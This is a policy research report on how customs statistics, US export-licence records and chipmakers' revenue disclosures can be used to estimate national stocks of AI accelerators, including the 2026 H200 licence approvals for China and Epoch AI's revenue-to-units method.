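# Customs Statistics and Export-Licence Records as Evidence of National AI Accelerator Stocks

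## What a national stock of AI chips is, and which records a chip leaves behind

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. A country's national stock is all the AI chips physically in its territory on a given date. No government publishes a full count, so researchers estimate the total from documents that companies and officials produce for other purposes: export licences, company accounts, customs statistics, shipping entries and files from smuggling prosecutions.

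One reason to estimate national stocks of AI chips is that a treaty could use the estimates to determine when it takes effect. Some treaties take effect only once the countries that matter most have joined. The Paris Agreement on climate change needed at least 55 parties that together accounted for at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. An AI treaty could similarly enter into force once countries holding, say, 60% of the world's AI computing power had ratified it. Without such a rule, countries with few chips could bring a treaty into force on their own. The text proposed in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, even if the two countries that ratified it had almost no AI chips and the United States and China stayed out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of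 Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its draft on a coalition that the United States and China would lead.

A share rule is somewhere in between, but it works only if somebody knows each country's share. The shares were easier to establish for the Paris Agreement negotiators because governments were already reporting their emissions to the United Nations, whereas they file no comparable report on their chips.

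### The route of one chip

An Nvidia accelerator in a Texas data centre starts as a design that Nvidia sends to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) for fabrication. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, most of them in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation whose estimates underlie much of the public work on this subject. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory and ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor in one package. This package is the first thing that can be counted as an accelerator. TSMC has production records, but it does not publish how many chips it makes for each customer.

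Nvidia then sells the chip and invoices its immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers rather than the one that will run them. Nvidia books the revenue when it delivers to that customer, so, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, its sales figures include chips that have not yet reached their final owners. An invoice is good evidence that a chip exists and that somebody paid for it, but weaker evidence of the country where it will end up.

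Exporters need a US licence before they ship a powerful chip to China, but a chip bound for Texas needs no export licence. An exporter that gets a licence may still ship nothing. US licensing records cover more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips approved for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

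Next the assembler mounts the chip in a server, usually alongside several others, and the server crosses a border. The exporter files a declaration with Taiwanese customs and the importer files one with US customs. Both declarations give a tariff code, a value, a quantity and a partner country for the server rather than the chips inside it, so a server with eight accelerators is recorded as one server. Miller (2025), in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, compares this to the way customs officials record an imported car without counting its wheels.

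If the assembler works in Mexico instead, the same chip appears in four declarations: as a component leaving Taiwan and entering Mexico, then as part of a computer leaving Mexico and entering the United States. An analyst looking only at component imports would conclude that Mexico had kept the chip. Trade figures for semiconductors of all kinds already have this problem on a large scale. Vietnam, which assembles phones and other electronics, imports $48 billion of chips by Miller's account, compared with $40 billion for the United States, but most of Vietnam's imports leave again as packaged chips or inside finished devices.

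The export and import declarations for a shipment should match, but they sometimes differ widely. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets this gap as a possible sign of smuggling.

When a server arrives at the data centre, somebody signs a delivery note and the operator adds the server to its inventory. Engineers then mount it, connect it and switch it on. That can take weeks or months after delivery, by Epoch AI's estimate, and longer if the local grid cannot supply the power. Researchers could locate chips almost perfectly using delivery notes and inventories, but these are private and outsiders hardly ever see them. The records researchers can get therefore come mostly from when the chip is in transit.

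US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, and it now builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain. An Ascend chip finished in a Chinese factory and installed in a Chinese data centre never crosses a border as an accelerator, so customs files contain no entry for it. Researchers have to estimate the number of these chips from company reports and from what they know about Chinese factories.

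### Location, ownership and use

"China's chips" can mean chips in China, chips that Chinese companies own, or chips that Chinese companies use. People often quote a figure for one of these as if it measured another.

Estimates of a country's stock can differ greatly depending on whether they include chips its companies use remotely in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (a unit of computing power, explained below). This includes about 460,000 from legal purchases abroad, 452,000 from smuggling, 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers and 1,026,000 that Chinese companies use over the internet in data centres outside China. The remote portion is the largest and least certain of the four. Without it, the total located in China is about 1.8 million. Using ChinaTalk's world total of 20 million, China's share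 is 14% with the remote portion and 9% without it.

ChinaTalk's remote-access estimate includes a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that it associates with the Chinese company ByteDance and the American company Oracle. If Oracle owns the chips and rents them to ByteDance, the cluster is Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. It should be counted only once, but under a treaty that referred only to "a country's computing power", each of the three governments would have grounds to claim it or disown it.

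Ownership is the best-documented of the three, because big buyers and sellers report to shareholders. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All five are American, but they build data centres in many countries, so not all of that computing power is in the United States. Chips are much harder to trace to a building than to an owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), drawing on Epoch's data, notes that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company, but had identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. The search for facilities covered only large sites, so a broader one would find more.

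It is even harder to tell who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), and developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many AI supercomputers remotely, so knowing where a machine is does not help much either.

Location looks like the most workable basis for a treaty, though it is not obviously the correct one. A government can inspect a building on its own territory or cut off its electricity, whoever owns the machines, but it can do neither to a building abroad. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compare where AI supply-chain companies have their headquarters with where they operate. Swiss-headquartered companies occupy nine positions in the supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one.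 Vietnamese-headquartered companies occupy one, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. They warn that neither headquarters nor operations in a country are enough to establish that its government has control.

### From flows to a stock

Customs and sales records measure flows: so many chips, or so many dollars' worth, in a month or a quarter. A stock is what has piled up. The two fit together through an accounting identity, which holds for any country and any period:

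**closing stock = opening stock + domestic production + imports (declared and undeclared) − exports and re-exports − retirements**

Re-exports are foreign chips that a country imports and then exports without substantially changing them. Retirements are chips that burn out or that their owners scrap.

The identity is true by definition, but the quality of the evidence varies widely from term to term. Declared imports and exports have official statistics, though these have the problems with servers and components described above. Domestic production is zero for most countries, but for China it is large and has to be estimated. There are no statistics on undeclared imports, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate would be roughly a third of the country's total. Estimates of national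 stocks usually leave out retirements. ChinaTalk's tally, for instance, does not deduct chips that have burnt out.

The opening stock is a fairly minor problem because there were not many modern AI chips before 2022. Epoch's estimates of national shares begin that year, which in effect sets the opening stock to zero. ChinaTalk estimates that China's legal purchases of the A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, came to about 62,000 H100-equivalents up to the US controls of October 2022. That is about 3% of ChinaTalk's figure for computing power on Chinese soil.

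Errors in the flows are more serious, because each one stays in the stock. Suppose an analyst's figure for a country's net imports is off by about 5,000 chips every quarter. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the stock estimate grows with the square root of the number of quarters, reaching around 22,000 chips after five years (20 quarters). If the analyst instead misses 5,000 smuggled chips every quarter, the errors add up, and after five years the estimate is 100,000 too low. Smuggling, neglected retirements and misread tariff codes all tend to produce errors that repeat in the same direction. Such errors can be exposed only by an independent check, such as a count of the machines themselves, and not by more quarters of the same data.

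*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the latest quarter's sales make up about a fifth of all the AI computing power ever sold. Old errors therefore shrink relative to the total, and an error about 2022 hardly matters by 2026. Errors about timing matter a lot, because last quarter's chips, about a fifth of the world's stock, could be counted in Taiwan, in the assembler's country or in the data centre's country. A treaty with a share rule would need to fix a date for the count, probably one far enough back for most of the chips to have arrived.

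### Counting chips and counting computing power

AI chips differ enormously in speed, so a count that treats them all alike can be very misleading.

The usual remedy is to count chips in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100 as its yardstick because it was the Nvidia chip in widest use in 2023 and 2024. A chip's H100e value is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. (Eight-bit arithmetic uses short, imprecise numbers, which are good enough for much AI work.) US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, at whichever bit length gives the highest result.

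Nvidia's specifications give the following values for the H100, for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US rules, and for the newer B200:

| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100e | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 1 | 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 |
| H20 | 296 | 296 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.15 | 296 × 8 ≈ 2,400 |
| B200 | 4,500 to 5,000, depending on the version | 2.3 to 2.5 | 36,000 to 40,000 |

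For these three chips the measures agree, since TPP is the 8-bit speed times eight. They differ for chips with no 8-bit mode. Epoch then uses the 16-bit speed, while TPP multiplies that speed by 16, so such a chip counts for twice as much relative to an H100 in TPP as it does in H100e. A treaty would have to specify which measure it uses. Scher and colleagues use H100-equivalents in their draft, which would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

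The choice between counting chips and counting computing power makes a much bigger difference. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought 1,495,352 H20s, equivalent to 223,658 H100e. A country with 100,000 B200s and nothing else would have about one-fifteenth as many chips but more computing power, because each B200 counts as 2.5 H100e, for a total of 250,000. Real national figures show the same effect. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's customs-based estimates. China's share of computing power is lower because it relies more heavily on slower models.

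Computing power is the better measure for most purposes, but it has its own bias toward training. Peak operations per second matter most for training a model, while running a finished model for users depends more on how quickly the chip can move data in and out of memory. The H20 is strong at this, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for running models, even though it counts as 0.15 of an H100 by computing power. Customs records could not settle the dispute if a government with a million H20s fairly objected that a treaty written in H100-equivalents undercounts what its chips can do, and a rival government replied that the treaty is about training.

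## Export licences: what they authorise and what they leave out

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a named recipient. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences that matter most for AI chips. Its files are more detailed than customs records in one respect, because exporters applying for a licence must state the chip model, the number of units, the buyer and the intended use. For example, a shipment recorded on a customs form as one server may appear in a licence application as eight H200s for a named company. But an application describes a proposed sale, which may not go ahead, and many sales need no licence.

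### Which chips and buyers need a licence

US export rules give every controlled item a classification number. Powerful AI chips come under 3A090, and the servers and circuit boards that contain them come under 4A090. The strictest part of 3A090 starts at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, or 1,600 if the chip is especially fast for its size. An H100, at about 15,800, is far above both thresholds. Even someone with full access to the licence files could not count AI chips by adding up the 3A090 entries, because 3A090 also covers high-bandwidth memory and exporters classify some AI hardware under other numbers, such as 5A992.z. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the latest rules, lists several of these other numbers.

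Chips below the thresholds may not appear in licence records. Exporters could sell one such chip, the H20, to China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it would need one. Most of the 1.5 million H20s that ChinaTalk counts in China arrived before then, so the records omit most of the stock of what is probably the most common American AI chip in the country.

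Whether a chip above the thresholds needs a licence depends on where it is going and who is buying it. The tightest rules apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China. Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to sell to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places, even if the chips will be used elsewhere, such as in a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore.

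It is less clear whether exporters always followed the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2026), the Commerce Department later acknowledged that this had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for over a year. But according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), dated 31 May, the requirement for these buyers was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and stayed in force. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that BIS wrote the guidance after receiving questions on this point. Some exporters may therefore have shipped without applying, so the lack of a licence for a Chinese-owned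 data centre abroad in that year is weak evidence that no chips went there.

A further rule of November 2026 formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. It also restored licence requirements for countries including most of the Gulf states, Central Asia and Vietnam, and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips sent there would be diverted. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and most of Europe still have no general licence requirement.

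### Why a chip from Taiwan can need an American licence

US export controls can apply to chips that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, they cover an advanced chip made abroad if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, and practically every leading chipmaker does. A server shipped from Taiwan to Dubai can therefore need a US licence.

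US export statistics cover only goods that leave US territory. Statisticians compile them from declarations that exporters file at departure, and the Taiwanese assembler files none. The Dubai server therefore appears in an application to BIS and in a Taiwanese export entry, but not in US trade figures. An analyst who compared US licences with US exports would find a large shortfall in exports even if every company had shipped everything it was licensed to ship.

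H200s for China are an exception, because the January 2026 rule that opened this trade applies only to exports from the United States and requires a laboratory there to test each shipment before it leaves. BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to send the chip to China directly from Taiwan. An H200 on the approved route therefore enters and leaves the United States, and both crossings should appear in US trade data, though mixed with other goods under the same tariff codes.

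### The January 2026 rule and its volume cap

Until 2026, an application to sell an H200 to China faced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would normally refuse it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit.

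To qualify, the exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders because of the sale to China
- the chips are not for military use, and military users will not get remote access to them
- the buyer has adequate physical security and screens its own customers
- exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of the volume shipped to customers in the United States for use there

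The last condition is a volume cap, which limits a product's exports to half of its US deliveries. The cap measures both in TPP and counts from the product's first US commercial shipment to the date of the application. Because both amounts are for the same product, counting chips would give the same result. A company that had delivered 1.6 million H200s to American customers could export up to 800,000, and that allowance would grow as it sold more in the United States. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a think-tank report, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. If the cap is the limiting condition, that estimate implies deliveries of about two million chips to American customers.

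To show that it is under the cap, an applicant must tell BIS how many units it has shipped for use in the United States, even though no licence covers those sales. A licensing system aimed at China therefore also collects running totals for part of the American stock. The applicant must also list any intended cloud customers from China and several other countries. One application can therefore contain the chips' location, their owner and some of their users, which are otherwise very hard to find together.

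### Sales that leave no licence

The biggest omission from export-licence records is the US stock, the largest of any country, because chips that stay in the United States need no export licence. Most sales to allied countries are missing too. A treaty rule based on countries' shares of the world stock needs a world total, and licences provide almost no information about most of that total.

Even for controlled destinations, not every shipment has its own licence. BIS can approve a data centre in advance as a "validated end user", and exporters may then send it designated items under a general authorisation, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Other shipments need no licence because they fall under an exception, such as the one for advanced chips that companies send abroad for manufacturing work. Smuggled chips and chips made in China's own factories are outside the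 licensing system.

A licence is normally valid for four years, so an exporter approved in spring 2026 could ship in 2029, or never. Several licences may also cover the same demand. TrendForce (2026), citing Reuters, reports that approved Chinese buyers could get H200s directly from Nvidia or through authorised intermediaries, and that the distributors Lenovo and Foxconn had received approval. If a company wants 50,000 chips and Nvidia and Lenovo each obtain a licence to supply them, the licences will total 100,000, twice the company's demand.

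### Who may see the files

Researchers usually cannot check any of this, because the law keeps licensing data secret. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires officials to withhold applications, licences and related information from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that releasing them is in the national interest. A relevant committee of Congress can get the information on request, but it may not disclose what companies submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

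Even lawmakers who have read a licence can say little about it. In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks reviewed an H200 licence recently issued to Nvidia and warned that it endangered national security. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026) reports that they did not go into details because of the disclosure restrictions. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, said that the department had given Congress a list of H200 applications and their status, but The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reports that this list was also confidential.

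### The 879,868 approvals

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made licensing records public under the Act. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The committee calls the release the most detailed public disclosure in the Act's history.

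*House panel releases records* (J News Network, 2026), an automated report by a local news site, gives exact totals. Across 21 applications, companies requested 3,444,160 chips and BIS approved 879,868, or about a quarter. The approvals cover H200s and MI325Xs from December 2025 through May 2026. The approved total is 88% of IFP's estimate of the most that the January rule could permit, and the requests were more than three times that estimate.

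The committee named four buyers in its summary, all of them on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The shares in this table follow from its figures:

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | about 608,000 | 69.1% |

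News reports name some of the others but give no quantities. TrendForce names ByteDance and JD.com. Forkast, also citing Reuters, adds ZTE Kangxun Telecom and the server maker Maginfra for H200s, and a Kingsoft subsidiary for AMD chips. The approvals Forkast reports became public only in July and may be later than the committee's records.

The committee's release does not break down the total between the H200 and the MI325X, which differ in computing power. An H200 has the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent (H100e), while an MI325X counts as about 1.3. The approvals therefore amount to between 880,000 H100e, if nearly all the chips are H200s, and 1.16 million, if nearly all are MI325Xs. The lower end is more likely, given how much of the reporting concerns Nvidia.

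The requests seem to overstate demand. In one application, dated 19 December 2025, Nvidia asked to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent, about three times the number that BIS approved for Tencent and its subsidiaries across all applications. Forkast reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in inventory. Total requests and orders are not quite comparable, because the applications also cover AMD's chips, but a gap of more than a million between them is what one would expect if sellers were applying to supply the same customers or asking for more than they expected to get.

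The approvals could contain duplicates too. According to TrendForce, the licence terms let each customer buy up to 75,000 chips. Alibaba's approved total is exactly 75,000, and Tencent's is 150,000. Tencent may have qualified through more than one subsidiary, or more than one seller may have held a licence to supply it. In the second case, the 150,000 figure would be an unreliable measure even of how many chips Tencent was allowed to buy.

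#### From approvals to deliveries

The label "Approved, not shipped" describes the position on 11 May, when BIS produced the summary, and does not cover later shipments. It agrees with other evidence from the time. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that a Commerce official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. In May, Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the chip but none had received it.

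Deliveries began in the summer. Kessler testified in July that there had been "very few". In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Deliveries now required a Chinese import licence as well as an American export licence, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. James puts that allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, but TrendForce's figure is 75,000.

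By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to the Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If "several" means five, they obtained 50,000 chips, just under 6% of the number approved. Nvidia told Reuters that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. Reuters, as quoted in Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026), also found roughly 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. Including those chips would make the percentage far higher.

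Counting approved chips as delivered would badly distort an estimate of China's stock. Adding 50,000 H200s to ChinaTalk's estimate of the stock on Chinese soil would barely change China's 9% share of the world total. Adding all 879,868 approved chips, assuming they were all H200s, would raise China's computing power by almost half and its share to about 13%.

It is easy to mistake chips approved for export for chips shipped. Commenting on the release, the former US official Chris McGuire said that over 30% of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies that the Pentagon designates as military. The four companies in the table do account for 31% of the total, but that total counts chips approved, not chips shipped. The approvals are good evidence for judging McGuire's point, which was that BIS had not reviewed the applications seriously, but much weaker evidence of where any chips are.

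### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

A new rule for data centres that serve Chinese companies from other countries came into force on the same day as the committee's disclosure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from getting round limits on physical shipments by renting machines in third countries.

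"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 760 H100s, or 300 to 330 B200s, which is small for a modern AI data centre. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single site or to a group of linked sites that share work as one system. It also applies if an operator puts chips it already has to a new use, for example by renting them to a Chinese customer two years after importing them. Operators that already provide this much computing power to such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

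This rule may prove more useful than the January one for estimating national stocks. If operators apply as the rule requires, BIS will for the first time receive documents from them about the machines that Chinese companies use remotely, which ChinaTalk could estimate only roughly. The applications would also help distinguish where machines are from who uses them, since a data centre in Malaysia would have to disclose its Chinese customers.

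The cluster in Johor that ChinaTalk links to Oracle and ByteDance shows how the provisions interact. Malaysia is one of the five countries for which chips now need a licence, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. If Oracle owns the cluster, the country rule would require only a report for new chips. The chips would still need a licence if ByteDance rents more than the threshold amount for anything except recommendations. In both cases BIS gets a record it might not have had before.

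Coverage will still have gaps. Operators can keep Chinese customers below the threshold or serve them from sites without a shared network. The exemption for recommender systems could be large, because the same machines can often run other kinds of AI, and an outsider cannot easily tell which they are running. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals contestable, so some operators may dispute that they need a licence.

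### A stock that licences help to measure: Microsoft in the United Arab Emirates

Licences are much more informative when the company that receives the chips publishes what it has done with them. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote on the company's website that licences from the Biden administration had allowed Microsoft to accumulate chips in the United Arab Emirates equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, in a mixture of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025 the Trump administration had granted further licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, in the form of Nvidia's much newer GB300s.

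The 21,500 figure is the stock Microsoft had already built up in the UAE, while the 60,400 figure is how much it was permitted to add. An A100 has about 0.32 times the speed of an H100, so Microsoft's UAE stock in autumn 2025 was about 6,800 H100e, and the licences allowed it to grow to about 25,800. The September licences give an earliest date for the expansion. If Microsoft later reported a total between those two figures, an analyst could work out how much of the permission it had used.

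Microsoft counted the chips in A100 equivalents, which makes the number look much larger than the number of physical processors. A GB300 does 8-bit arithmetic about eight times as fast as an A100, so 60,400 A100 equivalents would be perhaps 7,500 GB300s. Smith did not say how Microsoft made the conversion, and a different measure of speed would give a different count.

These figures cover only Microsoft's chips in the UAE, which leaves out a lot. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, several times Microsoft's allowance. The method could still work in the UAE, because chips sent there have generally needed licences, the buyers are few and large, and the country makes no advanced chips. If each major buyer published figures like Microsoft's, the total would be close to the national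 stock. For Germany or Japan, there are hardly any licences on which to base such an estimate.

### Reporting shipments against licences

Much of the uncertainty about the 879,868 chips would disappear if exporters reported what they shipped under each licence. A quarterly return could list the licence number, chip model, quantity, shipping date, receiving facility and unused balance. Analysts could then avoid counting unused licences as chips. Duplicate licences would matter less, because two sellers can hold permission for the same order but only one will fill it. Analysts could also assign chips to the right quarter, which is important when the world's stock is growing this fast.

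Parts of such a system exist already. Before each H200 shipment to China, the exporter must send BIS a laboratory's certificate. The laboratory may test a sample instead of every chip, but BIS should at least know that a shipment is coming. Companies exporting from the United States also file customs declarations, and the November rule adds reports for American-owned data centres in five countries. The main gap is the route described above, from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in a third country. US customs does not see these shipments, and BIS would depend on the exporter to report what it had shipped.

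Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) describes Mast's AI Overwatch Act, which would require the government to notify lawmakers of sales of chips at least as capable as the H20 to adversaries. That could help lawmakers oppose a sale, but a notification of a planned sale, like a licence, doesn't show that the chips were ever shipped.

Section 1761(h) already lets the Secretary of Commerce release licensing information in the national interest, so publication would not require a new law. Quarterly totals by country and chip model would be enough to estimate stocks without naming buyers, although in a country with only one or two buyers the total would identify them. The totals would still not show what happened to chips after delivery. If a buyer in Malaysia received 5,000 licensed chips and resold them abroad the next month, Malaysia's total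 would be 5,000 too high until someone inspected the buyer's site.

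## Manufacturers' sales figures: from revenue to chips and places

Chip companies' accounts cover most of the sales that need no export licence, including sales inside the United States. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data-centre products. To use such a figure in a national estimate, analysts must estimate how many chips it represents and which countries they went to. Analysts can now estimate the number of chips fairly well, but sales figures rarely show the countries.

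### What companies disclose

US accounting rules require a listed company to report revenue for each main line of business, for its home country and for any other country that makes up a material part of the total. It must also report how much revenue came from any customer that provides 10% or more of the total, but it need not name the customer. It can choose how to assign revenue to countries but must explain its method. It does not have to publish how many chips it sold, which models they were, what they cost or where it sent them.

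Nvidia's filings give its biggest customers' shares of revenue or unpaid bills, but not their names. In October 2025, four direct customers accounted for 22%, 17%, 14% and 12% of the money owed to Nvidia, according to Game Industry Library's *Nvidia 10-Q Q3 FY2025 November 2025* (2025). Direct customers are often server assemblers, so these shares do not show who ended up with the chips. Nvidia also estimates its sales to indirect customers, who buy through assemblers and distributors. It attributed about 19% of its revenue in the year to January 2024 to one of them, and *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* identifies Microsoft as the main candidate.

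The company decides whether to disclose anything further. The table summarises what the main chip designers publish, based on Epoch AI's notes on each.

| Company | What it publishes | What analysts have to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Data-centre revenue, and occasional totals of chips sold | Mix of models, prices, units |
| AMD | Data-centre revenue, with AI chips and ordinary server processors combined | AI chips' share, mix, prices, units |
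| Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs | AI revenue, with custom chips and networking combined | Google's share, mix, prices, units |
| Amazon | One total for one model, the Trainium2 | Timing, and all other models |
| Cambricon, a Chinese designer | Units made and sold, all products combined | AI chips' share |
| Huawei | No usable sales figures for its AI chips | Everything |

Estimating chip numbers is much easier when a company publishes unit sales, as Cambricon does. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips meant for use outside data centres, which leaves about 110,000 AI chips, or roughly 29,000 H100e. For AMD, even the revenue from AI chips is uncertain, because the company does not regularly separate it from other data-centre revenue. AMD disclosed that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion of its $12.6 billion data-centre revenue in 2024. For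 the second quarter of 2025, Epoch estimates the AI share at 25% to 40%.

### How Nvidia assigns revenue to countries

Until 2025 Nvidia assigned revenue to the country where it billed the customer. On that basis, it attributed 18% of its revenue, or about $24 billion, to Singapore in its annual report for the year to January 2025. Nvidia stated in the same report that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing and that shipments there made up less than 2% of revenue. In February 2025 Tan See Leng, a Singaporean trade minister, told parliament that physical deliveries to the country were less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

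One per cent of that year's revenue is $1.3 billion, so at least $22 billion of the goods billed to Singapore went somewhere else. At 2024 prices, $22 billion would have bought nearly 800,000 H100s. An analyst who assumed the chips were where they were billed would have wrongly counted Singapore among the world's largest holders of AI chips. Centralised invoicing would produce this gap between billings and shipments with or without smuggling, so the billing figures are not good evidence of whether chips were reaching China through Singapore, though some observers took the gap as a sign that they were.

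Nvidia has since switched to basing its country figures on where customers have their headquarters, as its annual report for the year to January 2026, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, confirms. Its filing for the quarter to October 2025 already described customers this way. Nvidia warns in the annual report that the end customer and the shipping location may both be in a different country from the headquarters.

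The new basis removes the Singapore anomaly but creates others. opencapital.sh's *United States — Revenue* puts Nvidia's American revenue at $63.8 billion for the quarter to April 2026, or 78% of its total. That figure includes revenue from chips that American companies bought for data centres in Europe, Asia or the Gulf.

Taiwan's figure now also looks far too large. About 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, or some $43 billion, came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan. Many of these are presumably server assemblers such as Foxconn. Epoch AI notes Nvidia's estimate that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The change of method also means that old and new filings aren't comparable, so a sharp drop in Singapore's revenue between them may not reflect any change in where the chips went.

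### From revenue to a number of chips

Since the country figures are so unreliable, Epoch AI begins with a world total. Its AI Chip Sales data covers Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For Nvidia, much the largest of these, Epoch AI goes through the following steps:

1. **Revenue.** It takes Nvidia's data-centre revenue and removes networking equipment, leaving what Nvidia calls compute. In the year to January 2025 data-centre revenue was $115.3 billion and compute revenue was $102.3 billion. It then takes off another 1–5% for software and cloud services.
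2. **Product mix.** It divides compute revenue among chip models, mostly using remarks that Nvidia's executives make when they present results. They said, for example, that Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300) made up "nearly 70%" of compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025.
3. **Price.** It collects prices from press reports and analysts. For the H100 and H200 in 2024, its range is $25,000 to $32,000.
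4. **Units.** It divides each model's revenue by its price.
5. **H100e.** It multiplies the units by the chip's H100e value.
6. **Uncertainty.** A computer repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges. The median result becomes the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles become the range.

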